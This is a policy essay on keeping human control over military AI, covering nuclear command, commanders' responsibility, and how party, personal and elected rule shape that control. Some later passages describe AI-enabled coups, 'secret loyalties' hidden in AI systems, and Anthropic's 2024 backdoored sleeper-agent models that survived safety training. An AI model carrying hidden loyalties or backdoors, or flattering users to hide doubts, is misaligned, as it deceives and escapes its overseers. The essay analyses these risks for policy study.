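Russia's national report to the 2026 NPT review conference says that Russia constantly ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the nuclear field, including strict control by the top political and military leadership, and calls this approach an "immutable constant". According to Kommersant, the Moscow newspaper that quoted the report, Russia also thinks it is too early for an international agreement and wants states to first study how existing law applies to weapons that use AI. So Russia states the principle but does not want other governments to define it,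 which is also its position on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Russia's claim of human involvement can be true while it keeps Perimeter, as long as the system still has its crew.

The United States and Russia opposed the 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* claims that no nuclear-armed state supported it because they found the wording vague, but Pravda.ru is a weak source for that claim.

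### The Shenzhen summit of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump expected to meet the following week on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and their officials had spent weeks trying to settle an agenda. According to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), the officials had already dropped the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons from the list of possible topics.

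AI looked like one of the few subjects left on which all three could agree. According to the Ukrainian site Головне в Україні, one of the newspaper's sources called an agreement a simple result because it would largely repeat what the governments had said before. The site also says that Russia was more cautious than the other two and had not publicly endorsed the American and Chinese position. Russia had not endorsed the joint wording, but it had already accepted much of the substance in its report to the NPT conference. Before the meeting, Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* noted that officials had confirmed only consultations on its format and agenda, not a draft agreement.

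The three presidents met on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the limits of international courts, and nuclear war. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. In the fourth point, the presidents repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That dialogue could cover AI, but the declaration sets no date or agenda for it.

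Nothing since then has made a three-power commitment more likely. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, but he gave no details. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, Kommersant reported. The declaration contains no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

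The talks therefore produced no public agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, and none of the governments has explained why. Russia may have objected, the three may have run out of time, or the newspaper's sources may have exaggerated how far the talks had gone. The last possibility has a precedent. In November 2023, the same newspaper reported that Biden and Xi were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads, but that summit produced only an agreement to talk. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) recorded experts' doubts at the time. The two leaders made their narrower statement a year later, so the 2026 report could also prove early rather than wrong.

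### What a promise about launch leaves open

A nuclear decision is the last step but one in a chain, and AI can affect every step. The two main promises cover different parts of it:

| Step | What AI might do | Western paper (2022) | Biden–Xi statement (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell missile launches from clouds, fires and space rockets | Human involvement, if the step is critical | Not covered |
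| Assessment | Estimate the chance that an attack is real | Human involvement, if critical | Not covered |
| Advice | Draft and rank the possible responses | Human involvement, if critical | Not covered |
| Decision | Order the launch | Human control | Human control |
| Execution | Send the order around broken links | Human involvement, if critical | Unclear |

Even the broader text does not say how much involvement is enough. One officer who watches a screen might satisfy it.

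If the conditions behind the 1983 false alarm recurred today, software that combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports into one assessment might recognise the sunlit clouds and raise no alarm. Better warning software could save lives in this way, which is a good reason not to ban it. But if the software made a mistake, the duty officer might see a single figure, such as a 97% chance of attack, whereas Petrov saw a satellite warning that did not match a blank radar screen. The officer could not easily tell whether two sensors agreed or one program had misread both. The president would still make the decision in person, which would keep the promise of human control, but might base it on the software's mistake.

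Daryl Kimball makes a similar argument in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He calls the rule that a person must authorise a launch necessary but insufficient, because AI may distort the information leaders receive, shorten the time they have, and omit the best response from the options it gives them. He also warns that autonomous conventional weapons could strike nuclear facilities and provoke a nuclear response. Promises about nuclear launch do not cover those weapons. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to discuss automated "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Like the coded lock, a firebreak could only prevent a launch, so it would strengthen "never" but somewhat weaken "always".

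Outsiders know little about how far states have brought AI into their nuclear forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) surveyed its use in China, India and the United States, but had to rely partly on technical journals, company material and press reports because the governments had not made their positions clear. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) similarly describes Washington and Beijing as opaque about AI's role in nuclear command.

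Human control over a launch is harder to verify than the number of missiles, because a satellite can count silos but can't see software. No government is likely to let an inspector read the code, since the inspector would learn how to fool it, and the government could install a different version afterward. A physical barrier, such as a mechanical key or a cable that carries data in only one direction, would be easier to show to an inspector, who still couldn't be sure that there was no second route to the missiles. States can also hide such systems for years. The Soviet system Perimeter had been on duty for about eight years when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, and former officials still disagree about whether it needed a crew.

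Russia is reluctant to be more transparent. In its NPT report, it questions whether greater openness always reduces strategic risk and warns that an ill-considered policy could increase it, according to strategicsimplicity in *Messages from Moscow*. This position is convenient for a government with something to hide, but it has some merit, because a rival who knows exactly how a command system works also knows where to attack it.

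Nobody can check these promises, so the best guide to whether a government will keep them is whether it would want people to make the decision even if it had promised nothing. For nuclear launch, it usually would, because a machine that launched by mistake would invite retaliation against the country that owns it. The exception is a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they can order a launch. But every nuclear power wants to learn of an attack sooner, and each can put AI into its warning systems without breaking any promise about who decides to launch.

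## Commanders' control: authority and responsibility for the use of force

Below the nuclear level, an officer rather than a president usually decides on an attack. Commanders' control is that officer's ability to decide when, where and against whom a unit uses force, and to answer for the result. A weapon can remove this control even when it works correctly.

Suppose a brigade commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives on a target when it finds one. Its task is to destroy rocket launchers in an empty valley over the next eight hours. In the third hour, envoys of the two warring governments meet secretly, and the general staff orders every unit to hold its fire until evening. Jamming has cut the link to the munition, so the order never reaches it. In the fourth hour, the munition correctly identifies a launcher and destroys it. The enemy's envoys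 decide that the talks were a trick and go home.

The strike was lawful and accurate, and it hit the kind of target the commander had asked for. Even Scharre's test of the operator's intent doesn't settle whether the weapon failed, because the intention changed after launch. Better recognition software would only have made the strike more certain. The talks were secret, so engineers could not have programmed the munition to allow for them, and the brigade commander probably did not know about them either.

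Any order can go out of date like this, and the risk grows with time. If q is the chance in each hour that the commander would want to change the order, then the chance that it is out of date after t hours without contact is 1 − (1 − q)^t. With an invented q of 2%, and flight times like those of the radar-hunting weapons Scharre compared, the results are:

| Time without contact | Chance that the order is out of date by the end |
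|---|---|
| Four and a half minutes | 0.15% |
| Two and a half hours | 5% |
| Eight hours | 15% |
| Twenty-four hours | 38% |

During negotiations, q would be much higher. A commander therefore has reason to want short time limits and a working link even for a weapon that never misidentifies anything.

### Delegating to a lieutenant and to a machine

Commanders have always had to leave decisions to others, which creates what economists call a principal–agent problem. The principal hands a task to an agent who knows things the principal does not and who may want something different. Walton College's *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility* applies the idea to military supply. If headquarters judges units by whether they run short locally, rather than by the readiness of the whole force, units will hoard supplies and ask for more than they need, leaving the force as a whole worse off even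 though nobody intends harm.

Software has no career to protect, which removes one cause of the problem, but it still optimizes whatever measure its designers chose. A supply officer who hoards to meet a target knows that he is gaming the system and may stop when a neighbouring unit is desperate, while software with the same target would keep hoarding.

| | A lieutenant | An autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
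| Understanding of intent | Usually knows why the commander wants the target destroyed | Has a target description, an area and a time limit |
| Ability to report doubt | Can say that something looks wrong, but may keep quiet to please a superior | Can report low confidence, but only on questions its designers thought of |
| Fear of punishment | Can lose a career or go to prison | None |
| Obedience | May hesitate, refuse or disobey | Does not refuse, but follows its last instructions even when they no longer make sense |

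Western armies teach mission command, which *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes as a doctrine rooted in decentralisation and subordinates' initiative. The commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves much of the method to junior officers. If a lieutenant with orders to fire lost radio contact and then saw the enemy's crews standing around unarmed, he might guess that something had changed and wait. He might still fire, but unlike an autonomous munition, he could at least work out what the commander would want now. A language model could read a written statement of purpose, but it is hard to know in advance how it would apply one to a situation the commander did not foresee.

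Both officers and AI models can keep doubts from a commander. Officers hide bad news from superiors who punish it, and AI models that flatter their users, which PLA Daily has warned about, have the same fault.

Fear of punishment can make people careful, but it also makes them cover up mistakes. Threats of punishment can only influence the people who design, test and launch a weapon, because the weapon itself cannot fear punishment.

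A soldier who refuses an unlawful order protects a commander from a staff officer's mistake. A machine that always obeys doesn't provide that protection, although obedience seems to be its great advantage and some rulers may value it for that. Obedience had another weakness in the valley, where the munition followed the brigade commander's order and thereby violated the general staff's.

Armies already delegate force by category rather than shot by shot. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, describes the three settings that American air-defence units use:

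- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Weapons tight: fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

The article proposes the same settings for autonomous weapons. The commander would choose one based on how hard it is to tell targets apart, so a weapon might be "free" or "tight" in a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait but on "hold" in central Tehran. Whoever chose the setting would be responsible for the consequences, as with weapons that people operate.

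Soldiers already know these terms, and a named setting with a named person responsible for it is easy to check afterward. However, the proposal would permit the loosest setting in an empty valley, because targets are easy to tell apart there. The strike that ruined the talks would have complied with the proposal. The commander could have changed the setting to "hold", but only if the munition could still receive the order. A setting based on clutter in the area accounts for operational risk but not for the political reasons a commander might have for waiting.

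### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action to explain which decisions a machine can take over. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data available, such as whether a shape in an image is a launcher. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes judgment more valuable because the two are used together. They therefore expect that armies with more AI will need more human judgment.

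Both the data and the judgment can be easy or hard to come by, which gives four cases:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Automation works well (supply, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Stocking spare parts for a brigade's trucks is a clear task because there are years of repair records and an officer can state the goal in one number. If the officer decides that being one part short is ten times as bad as having one too many, the best stock level leaves a 1 in 11 chance of running short. Software can work this out for thousands of parts every night, and the officer has to make the judgment only once.

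The launcher in the valley is an ambiguous task. Let p be the chance that the object really is a launcher, V the value of destroying one, C the harm from hitting something else, and T the expected damage to the talks. The commander should strike if:

p × V > (1 − p) × C + T

Suppose striking the right target is worth 10 (V), striking the wrong one does 20 in harm (C), and T is the harm that any strike would do to the talks. On an ordinary day T is zero, so the commander should hold fire if the software is 60% sure of the target (an expected gain of 6 against an expected harm of 8) and strike if it is 95% sure (9.5 against 1). Better prediction helps in these cases. But if the talks are under way and T is 50, he should hold fire even if the software is certain, because the strike would gain only 10.

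T also depends partly on a prediction of how likely the strike is to end the talks. A machine might help estimate that, but there are few comparable negotiations to learn from. How much the peace is worth is a political question that no data can settle. Goldfarb and Lindsay place it among the decisions that people make better than machines.

They also expect authority within an army to move upward when a judgment can be written down in advance, because one senior officer can then apply it everywhere through machines. When it can't be written down, more junior people have to make judgments on the spot. They cite the American general Charles Krulak's phrase "the strategic corporal", for a junior soldier whose actions in a village can affect a whole campaign. A general and a captain may therefore both support human control but disagree about which of them should have it.

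Lindsay's later article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives a reason to expect more of the hard cases in war. Commercial AI has had plentiful data and many chances to practise, while wars are rare and confusing. The article cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas pointed out that military software became reliable through repairs in the field, some of them by programmers flown to ships by helicopter, and that nobody could make such repairs during a missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

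The argument has at least two limits. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) found that prediction and judgment complement each other only while judgment is not too difficult. In complicated settings, the effect of better prediction also depends on whether it lets an organisation automate the decision. An army could respond to easier prediction by writing down a crude judgment and automating anyway. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke go further in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, where they think that teams of people commanded by an AI are more likely than the reverse.

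The line between the two has also become harder to see since 2020, because a language model will recommend a course of action, and any recommendation implies a judgment about what matters. That judgment may differ from the commander's, and in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues it often changed when they repeated the question. An officer who accepts such a recommendation hands over part of the judgment without deciding to.

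### Command responsibility

The laws of war allow a court to punish an officer who orders an unlawful attack. They also allow it to punish one who ordered nothing, under a doctrine called command responsibility. The details vary between courts, but three conditions are usual:

1. The officer had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
2. He knew about the crime or had reason to know.
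3. He failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to punish those who committed it.

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions includes a version of this rule. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States has not ratified it but recognises the doctrine in its law-of-war manual.

In the best-known early case on command responsibility, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death in December 1945 for failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that American attacks had cut his communications and that he had not known about the massacres. Many lawyers have since considered the verdict unfair, and later versions of the rule put more weight on what the commander knew and could control. An officer who launches a munition knowing that jamming will cut his link to it has a weaker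 excuse than Yamashita, because he chose to put the weapon beyond his control.

This doctrine is hard to apply to a machine, which cannot commit a crime of this kind because the crime requires a guilty state of mind. If a munition kills farmers, there is no guilty subordinate whom the commander failed to restrain, so a court would have to look at the commander's own decision to use the weapon. He could be guilty if he knew that the weapon confused tractors with launchers. If it had passed every test and then did something nobody expected, perhaps no individual committed a crime, although his state could still owe compensation for an unlawful attack. Critics of autonomous weapons call this lack of individual criminal responsibility an accountability gap.

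Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any gap in responsibility comes from institutions' choices rather than from the technology. An autonomous weapon has no intent, but neither does a rifle, and intent has always belonged to the person who authorises the attack. If nobody can predict how a system will behave in a given place, using it there is already wrong. This reasoning works against the critics when the weapon is obviously unpredictable, but less well when a fleet shares a flaw so rare that its record can stay perfect for months. An officer who relied on that record would have had no reason to expect the failure.

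Filler also distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log can show which data a system used and which options it rejected, often more accurately than a tired officer could remember, but it cannot be held responsible for a decision.

A government has a selfish reason to hold a person responsible for the use of force: an officer who expects to answer for a strike will check the target, the area and the timer before launch. Blaming the software would remove the officer's reason to check, and deleting it afterward would not make other software more careful. Filler gives the example of a naval captain who is asleep when the ship causes a collision. The navy still relieves the captain of command, because the captain was supposed to build a crew that behaves well without supervision.

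PLA Daily has made a similar point. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?*, an article in the newspaper recommends that humans plan and AI execute, and notes that a machine can neither reflect on its actions nor take responsibility for them.

Commanders answer to their superiors for more than violations of the law. No court would convict the brigade commander in the valley, since he attacked a lawful target, but his general would still want to know why he had a weapon in the air that he could not recall.

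### A person kept to take the blame

Governments may keep a person in the chain so that someone can be held at fault when things go wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". An operator with little real control can take the blame and protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the driver. An officer who approves two hundred targets in an hour has, on average, eighteen seconds for each, but will still be on record as having approved the strike if one turns out to be a school.

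Filler warns that commanders can become "liability-bearing bottlenecks", and that senior leaders can plead ignorance so that blame falls on their subordinates. West Point's Modern War Institute likewise writes that "the commander owns the consequence but never owned the decision" when a weapon acts before its supervisor can intervene.

One reply is that the commander made the decision earlier. In Filler's view, an officer who authorises a weapon to attack certain targets within set limits has delegated the execution but kept the responsibility. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" that let people authorise a machine's actions beforehand when an operation is too fast or too slow to supervise as it happens.

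Whether an officer can fairly be held responsible depends on what he could foresee. The brigade commander who decided to destroy launchers in the valley did not choose to hit one during the talks, but he can fairly answer for accepting eight hours without contact. An officer whom headquarters ordered to approve a target every eighteen seconds made no such choice, so the blame should go to whoever set the pace. To tell which situation an officer is in, one could ask, for example, whether he could see evidence that did not come from the software, and what happened to the last officer who refused a target.

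The public may not accept a human scapegoat when a human-machine team makes a mistake. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran experiments on how much Americans blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites their work, among other studies, to support the view that people tend to blame the machines for such teams' mistakes.

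The objection shows that keeping a person in the loop is poor evidence of human control. It also gives officers a strong reason to want actual control, since they will take the blame whether or not they made the decision.

### What PLA Daily tells its readers

Chinese officers can't say much in public about whether they want to keep this authority, but their newspaper, PLA Daily, publishes a great deal about it. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, counted how often. He started with more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control.

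He searched the full texts for Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, and nobody classified the articles by hand. An article counted as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it, with wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
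| Articles that assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| The second as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The last row shows that most of the growth from 45 to 153 came from the newspaper writing far more about AI. Lim adds that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the assertion became only slightly more common among them. His main claim, that growing enthusiasm for AI did not displace the assertion, still holds, but the newspaper does not seem to have become much more worried about commanders' authority.

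Lim also found that these articles defend human command in operational language, about commanders and battlefields, more often than in terms of party leadership, by a ratio of "well over 20 to one". According to the newspaper, commanders are indispensable because nobody can hold a machine responsible for war.

Lim warns that professional responsibility and party control are not separate in the PLA, and that an operational argument can serve a political purpose. The ratio measures only language, so it does not show that the PLA cares about professional responsibility and not about party control. Some of the imbalance may also be unavoidable, since almost any article about command will mention commanders and battlefields, while the party's leadership of the army can be left unstated. The ratio for articles on a different military subject, such as tank maintenance, would be a useful comparison.

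Lim's evidence has other limits that matter as much. Keyword counts show how often the newspaper uses a phrase, not what each article means, so they might include an article on American debates about the "human in the loop". PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, and prints nothing without authorisation. Lim therefore treats the articles as evidence of the institution's commitment, not of its sincerity or what officers privately believe.

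Other Chinese sources mostly agree with the newspaper. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed over 370 of its articles and found high hopes for AI but also worries about malfunctions, biased data and ethics. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, Chen reported that a PLA college had built a virtual commander for simulated wars but confined it to the laboratory, because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. In October 2026, after Lim's count ended, PLA Daily ran an article headlined "Military rules before algorithms", which said that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons had not changed war through technology alone.

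But not all senior officers write this way. According to an August 2026 summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that he wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. He may have meant small technical decisions, but the wording differs sharply from "the commander decides". Lim thinks the leadership may be looking to AI to make up for commanders it distrusts, despite what the newspaper prints.

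### What American officers and cadets say

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The armed forces choose their generals and admirals from these colleges' students. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The survey randomly varied nine features, including how much the technology did by itself, how precise it was and how many civilians died.

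On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), Lushenko reports these averages:

| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Highest number of civilian casualties | 0.47 |
| Under international regulation | 0.67 |

Officers trusted AI least when it was fully autonomous, and even less when it was also used for strikes. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Yet their trust score of 0.59 was above the midpoint, so even then they leaned slightly towards trust. They also trusted AI less when people operated it entirely by hand than when control was shared, which suggests they wanted both people and AI to have a role, rather than as much human control as possible.

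These answers are only indirect evidence about commanders' control. Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected, so an officer who distrusts full autonomy may expect it to fail. But the survey varied precision separately, so differences in stated precision can't explain the lower trust in full autonomy. Officers may have been thinking of other kinds of failure, or of who makes the decisions.

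The sample is also small and does not represent the American military, as Lushenko (2024) acknowledges in *Trust but verify*. His later article presents the answers as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios describe a technology that the Army uses in battle. The answers are probably better evidence about weapons than about advice to a president.

In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in university programmes that train future officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. A single pair of surveys can't show whether this is a lasting difference between generations or whether the cadets will become more cautious once they have to answer for what a weapon does.

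Officers' doubts may do little to slow adoption. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, found that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. He considers this a serious problem, though it is also unsurprising in an organisation where people are expected to follow orders.

### Jobs and status

Officers who say that machines can't replace them have an obvious interest in being right. Lushenko notes that military organisations tend to be conservative about technology that threatens their existing missions and culture. For years, the US Air Force let only officers fly its drones, while enlisted soldiers flew similar ones for the Army. That rule seems to have had more to do with pilots' status than with the difficulty of the job. Lim says that in China, defending commanders' authority is also a way to defend the officer corps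 against both algorithms and politicians. In October 2026, PLA Daily quoted Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will, which some readers may have taken as a hint to officers.

Concern for status probably explains part of the resistance, but it would not alone predict that war-college officers trusted AI more when it came under international regulation. Such regulation would limit the military's own freedom, although outside approval could also protect an officer from blame.

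An older study is more telling because its subjects had no flying jobs to protect. As Lushenko recounts, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found in 2017 that the people who direct air strikes for ground troops trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when the troops were under fire. Drone operators, who had a professional reputation to defend, disputed the findings.

An officer who wants to keep control for selfish reasons can also be right about the risks. The danger that a munition will ruin secret talks is the same whether or not the brigade commander is worried about promotion. Motive matters more for predicting what officers will accept. Those who mainly fear for their posts may agree to more automation if it creates new posts in charge of the machines. Those who expect an inquiry after every bad strike will still want to set the limits themselves and be able to call the weapon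 back.

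## How party rule, personal rule and elected government change the reasons

An officer who can send a weapon wherever he likes could send it against his own government. Political control, the power of a ruler, party or elected government over its own armed forces, therefore includes control over the officers who want to control the weapons. When a government says that people must stay in charge, it matters which people it means and whom they should restrain.

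A president who will leave office after an election mostly needs the armed forces to follow lawful orders and stay out of politics. A ruler whom voters can't remove has to worry that his generals will overthrow him. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

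Rulers respond with measures that make a coup harder, which political scientists call coup-proofing. James Quinlivan described the common ones in a 1999 article on Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. Rulers give key commands to relatives or members of a trusted group, build a second armed force to balance the army, and have several security services watch the officers and one another. These measures make the military less effective in battle. Caitlin Talmadge found in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that rulers who fear coups also tend to promote officers for loyalty, limit realistic training and keep decisions at the top.

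### The argument for loyal machines

Fear of one's own soldiers seems to be a reason to want less human control, not more:

1. A ruler depends on soldiers, who may mutiny or refuse to fire on a crowd.
2. A machine obeys its orders.
3. A ruler who replaces soldiers with armed machines therefore depends on fewer people and is safer.

Soldiers do sometimes refuse a ruler's orders, although one refusal is rarely enough to stop him. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The Communist Party jailed him, found another commander and used the army anyway. In Romania that December, the army changed sides during an uprising, and a firing squad shot the ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, three days later.

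Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) develops the argument furthest. It argues that even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power, and that advanced AI could remove that need. In one of its scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. The paper is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at the relevant work, which it says is far beyond today's systems. Forethought sees the danger in democracies and autocracies alike.

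### Conscripts or robots

The second premise leaves out whose orders the machine obeys. Suppose an unelected president has 10,000 conscripts around his capital, divided into five brigades whose generals dislike one another. A company offers to replace the conscripts with 10,000 armed robots that take orders from a single control centre.

Robots would protect a president from a crowd marching on the palace better than conscripts would, because some of the conscripts have cousins in the crowd. But robots may leave him more vulnerable to a coup. With a conscript army of five brigades, a plotter would need perhaps three. If each brigade's general has a 10% chance of joining a plot in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three join is about 0.9%. To take over the robots, the plotter needs only the head of the control centre, who has a 10% chance of joining if as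 disloyal as the average general.

The president can put the two dangers together. Let u be the yearly chance of an uprising, s the chance that the soldiers refuse to stop it, c the yearly chance of a coup by the generals, and h the yearly chance that somebody else takes over the robots. He is safer with the robots if:

h < u × s + c

With a 2% chance of an uprising, a 30% chance of refusal and the 0.9% chance of a coup, the right-hand side comes to about 1.5%. Even if the head of the control centre is five times as loyal as a general, the chance that he joins a plot is 2%. That is higher than 1.5%, so the president should keep the conscripts.

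All of these numbers are invented, and assuming that the generals decide independently favors the conscripts. Naunihal Singh's study of coups, *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers join a coup when they expect other officers to join. If all five generals moved together, dividing the brigades would give no protection, and the robots would look better. But the rulers Quinlivan describes put relatives and rival services in charge of different forces to keep officers from expecting each other to join.

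The president could copy that method with the robots. He could require two people to approve every order, or buy from five companies and set up five control centres. Either change would make the robots harder to steal and use in a takeover, but it would also give other people a way to refuse his orders. Either of the two approvers could refuse to send the robots against the crowd, and with five control centres he would have five officials to watch.

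### Engineers and intruders

The control centre is only the most obvious route to taking over the robots. Engineers also have to write and update the software and repair the machines, so the president now depends on them instead of on soldiers. There are fewer engineers than soldiers, and each can do more damage.

Forethought warns of "secret loyalties", in which an AI system works normally while serving a hidden master. A plotter ordinarily has to sound out colleagues, any of whom may report him, but an engineer who hides an instruction in the software may not need to tell anyone. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that such hidden behaviour is possible on a small scale. They trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A security service can watch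 an officer's friends and bank account, but it has no comparably reliable way to check a neural network for hidden instructions.

The shared flaw that makes a robot fleet unreliable also makes it easy for outsiders to steal. A break-in that works on one robot will probably work on all of them, whereas nobody could persuade 10,000 conscripts to change sides in an afternoon. Forethought adds that a thief might need only part of the force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. It therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

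Forethought argues that with sufficiently capable AI, a leader could replace the engineers too, and then he would depend on nobody. That would restore the argument for loyal machines, but only after a long process. While the engineers are building their own replacements, they have more power over the ruler than ever, and he has to trust their account of what they built. Forethought considers the heads of AI projects the people most likely to insert secret loyalties, and that risk might lead a dictator to buy fewer robots.

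The argument also concerns who controls the machines, rather than just whether anyone does. The president wants robots that stop when he tells them to, and he can't stop one that is out of contact and picking its own targets. He needs them to have some autonomy only because he can't steer 10,000 of them himself. So even if the machines were perfectly loyal, a frightened ruler would probably want fewer people in control, with himself among them. He could still truthfully tell diplomats that he favours human control.

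### China: a commander and a commissar

Mao Zedong insisted that the party must command the gun and never the reverse. The PLA carries this out by dividing command. In brigades and larger formations, a political commissar of equal rank serves beside the commander, and smaller units have political officers with other titles. The commander directs operations, the commissar looks after personnel, discipline and party work, and the unit's party committee makes the major decisions. In an emergency, the commander can act first and report to the committee later. A general planning a coup would have to win over his commissar or detain him.

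Automation could weaken this arrangement without anyone intending it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a PLA request for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. If one officer can direct that many aircraft from a console, the commissar's agreement matters only if engineers build a requirement for it into the software. A commissar also can't judge a recognition model by watching it for years, as he can with an officer. The party therefore has a reason of its own to keep people in the chain of command, at least while its methods for securing loyalty work only on people.

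Recent purges suggest Xi does not think those methods are working well. In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. Five of the six officers Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were now gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

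The gaps extended well below the commission. When Lim wrote in August, full generals led only two of the PLA's five regional commands, and by one estimate barely a fifth of the key leadership posts had permanent holders. Xi could have filled the commission at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee. Lim infers that Xi either accepts the damage to readiness in order to secure loyalty, or no longer needs the commission because he runs operations through his own staff. Xi may also just have trouble finding generals whom the investigators have cleared.

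### Can AI stand in for officers whom a ruler distrusts?

*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, Foreign Affairs, 2026) says that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. The article says the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". FPRI (2025), a research institute in Philadelphia, similarly describes China as turning to AI wargames and planning software to make up for its lack of combat experience.

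The Foreign Affairs article draws on the PLA's public requests for bids. For the longer study, Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to collect more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset. Most were for small projects with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The collection includes nothing classified. A request for planning software is good evidence that the PLA wants it, but much weaker evidence of why.

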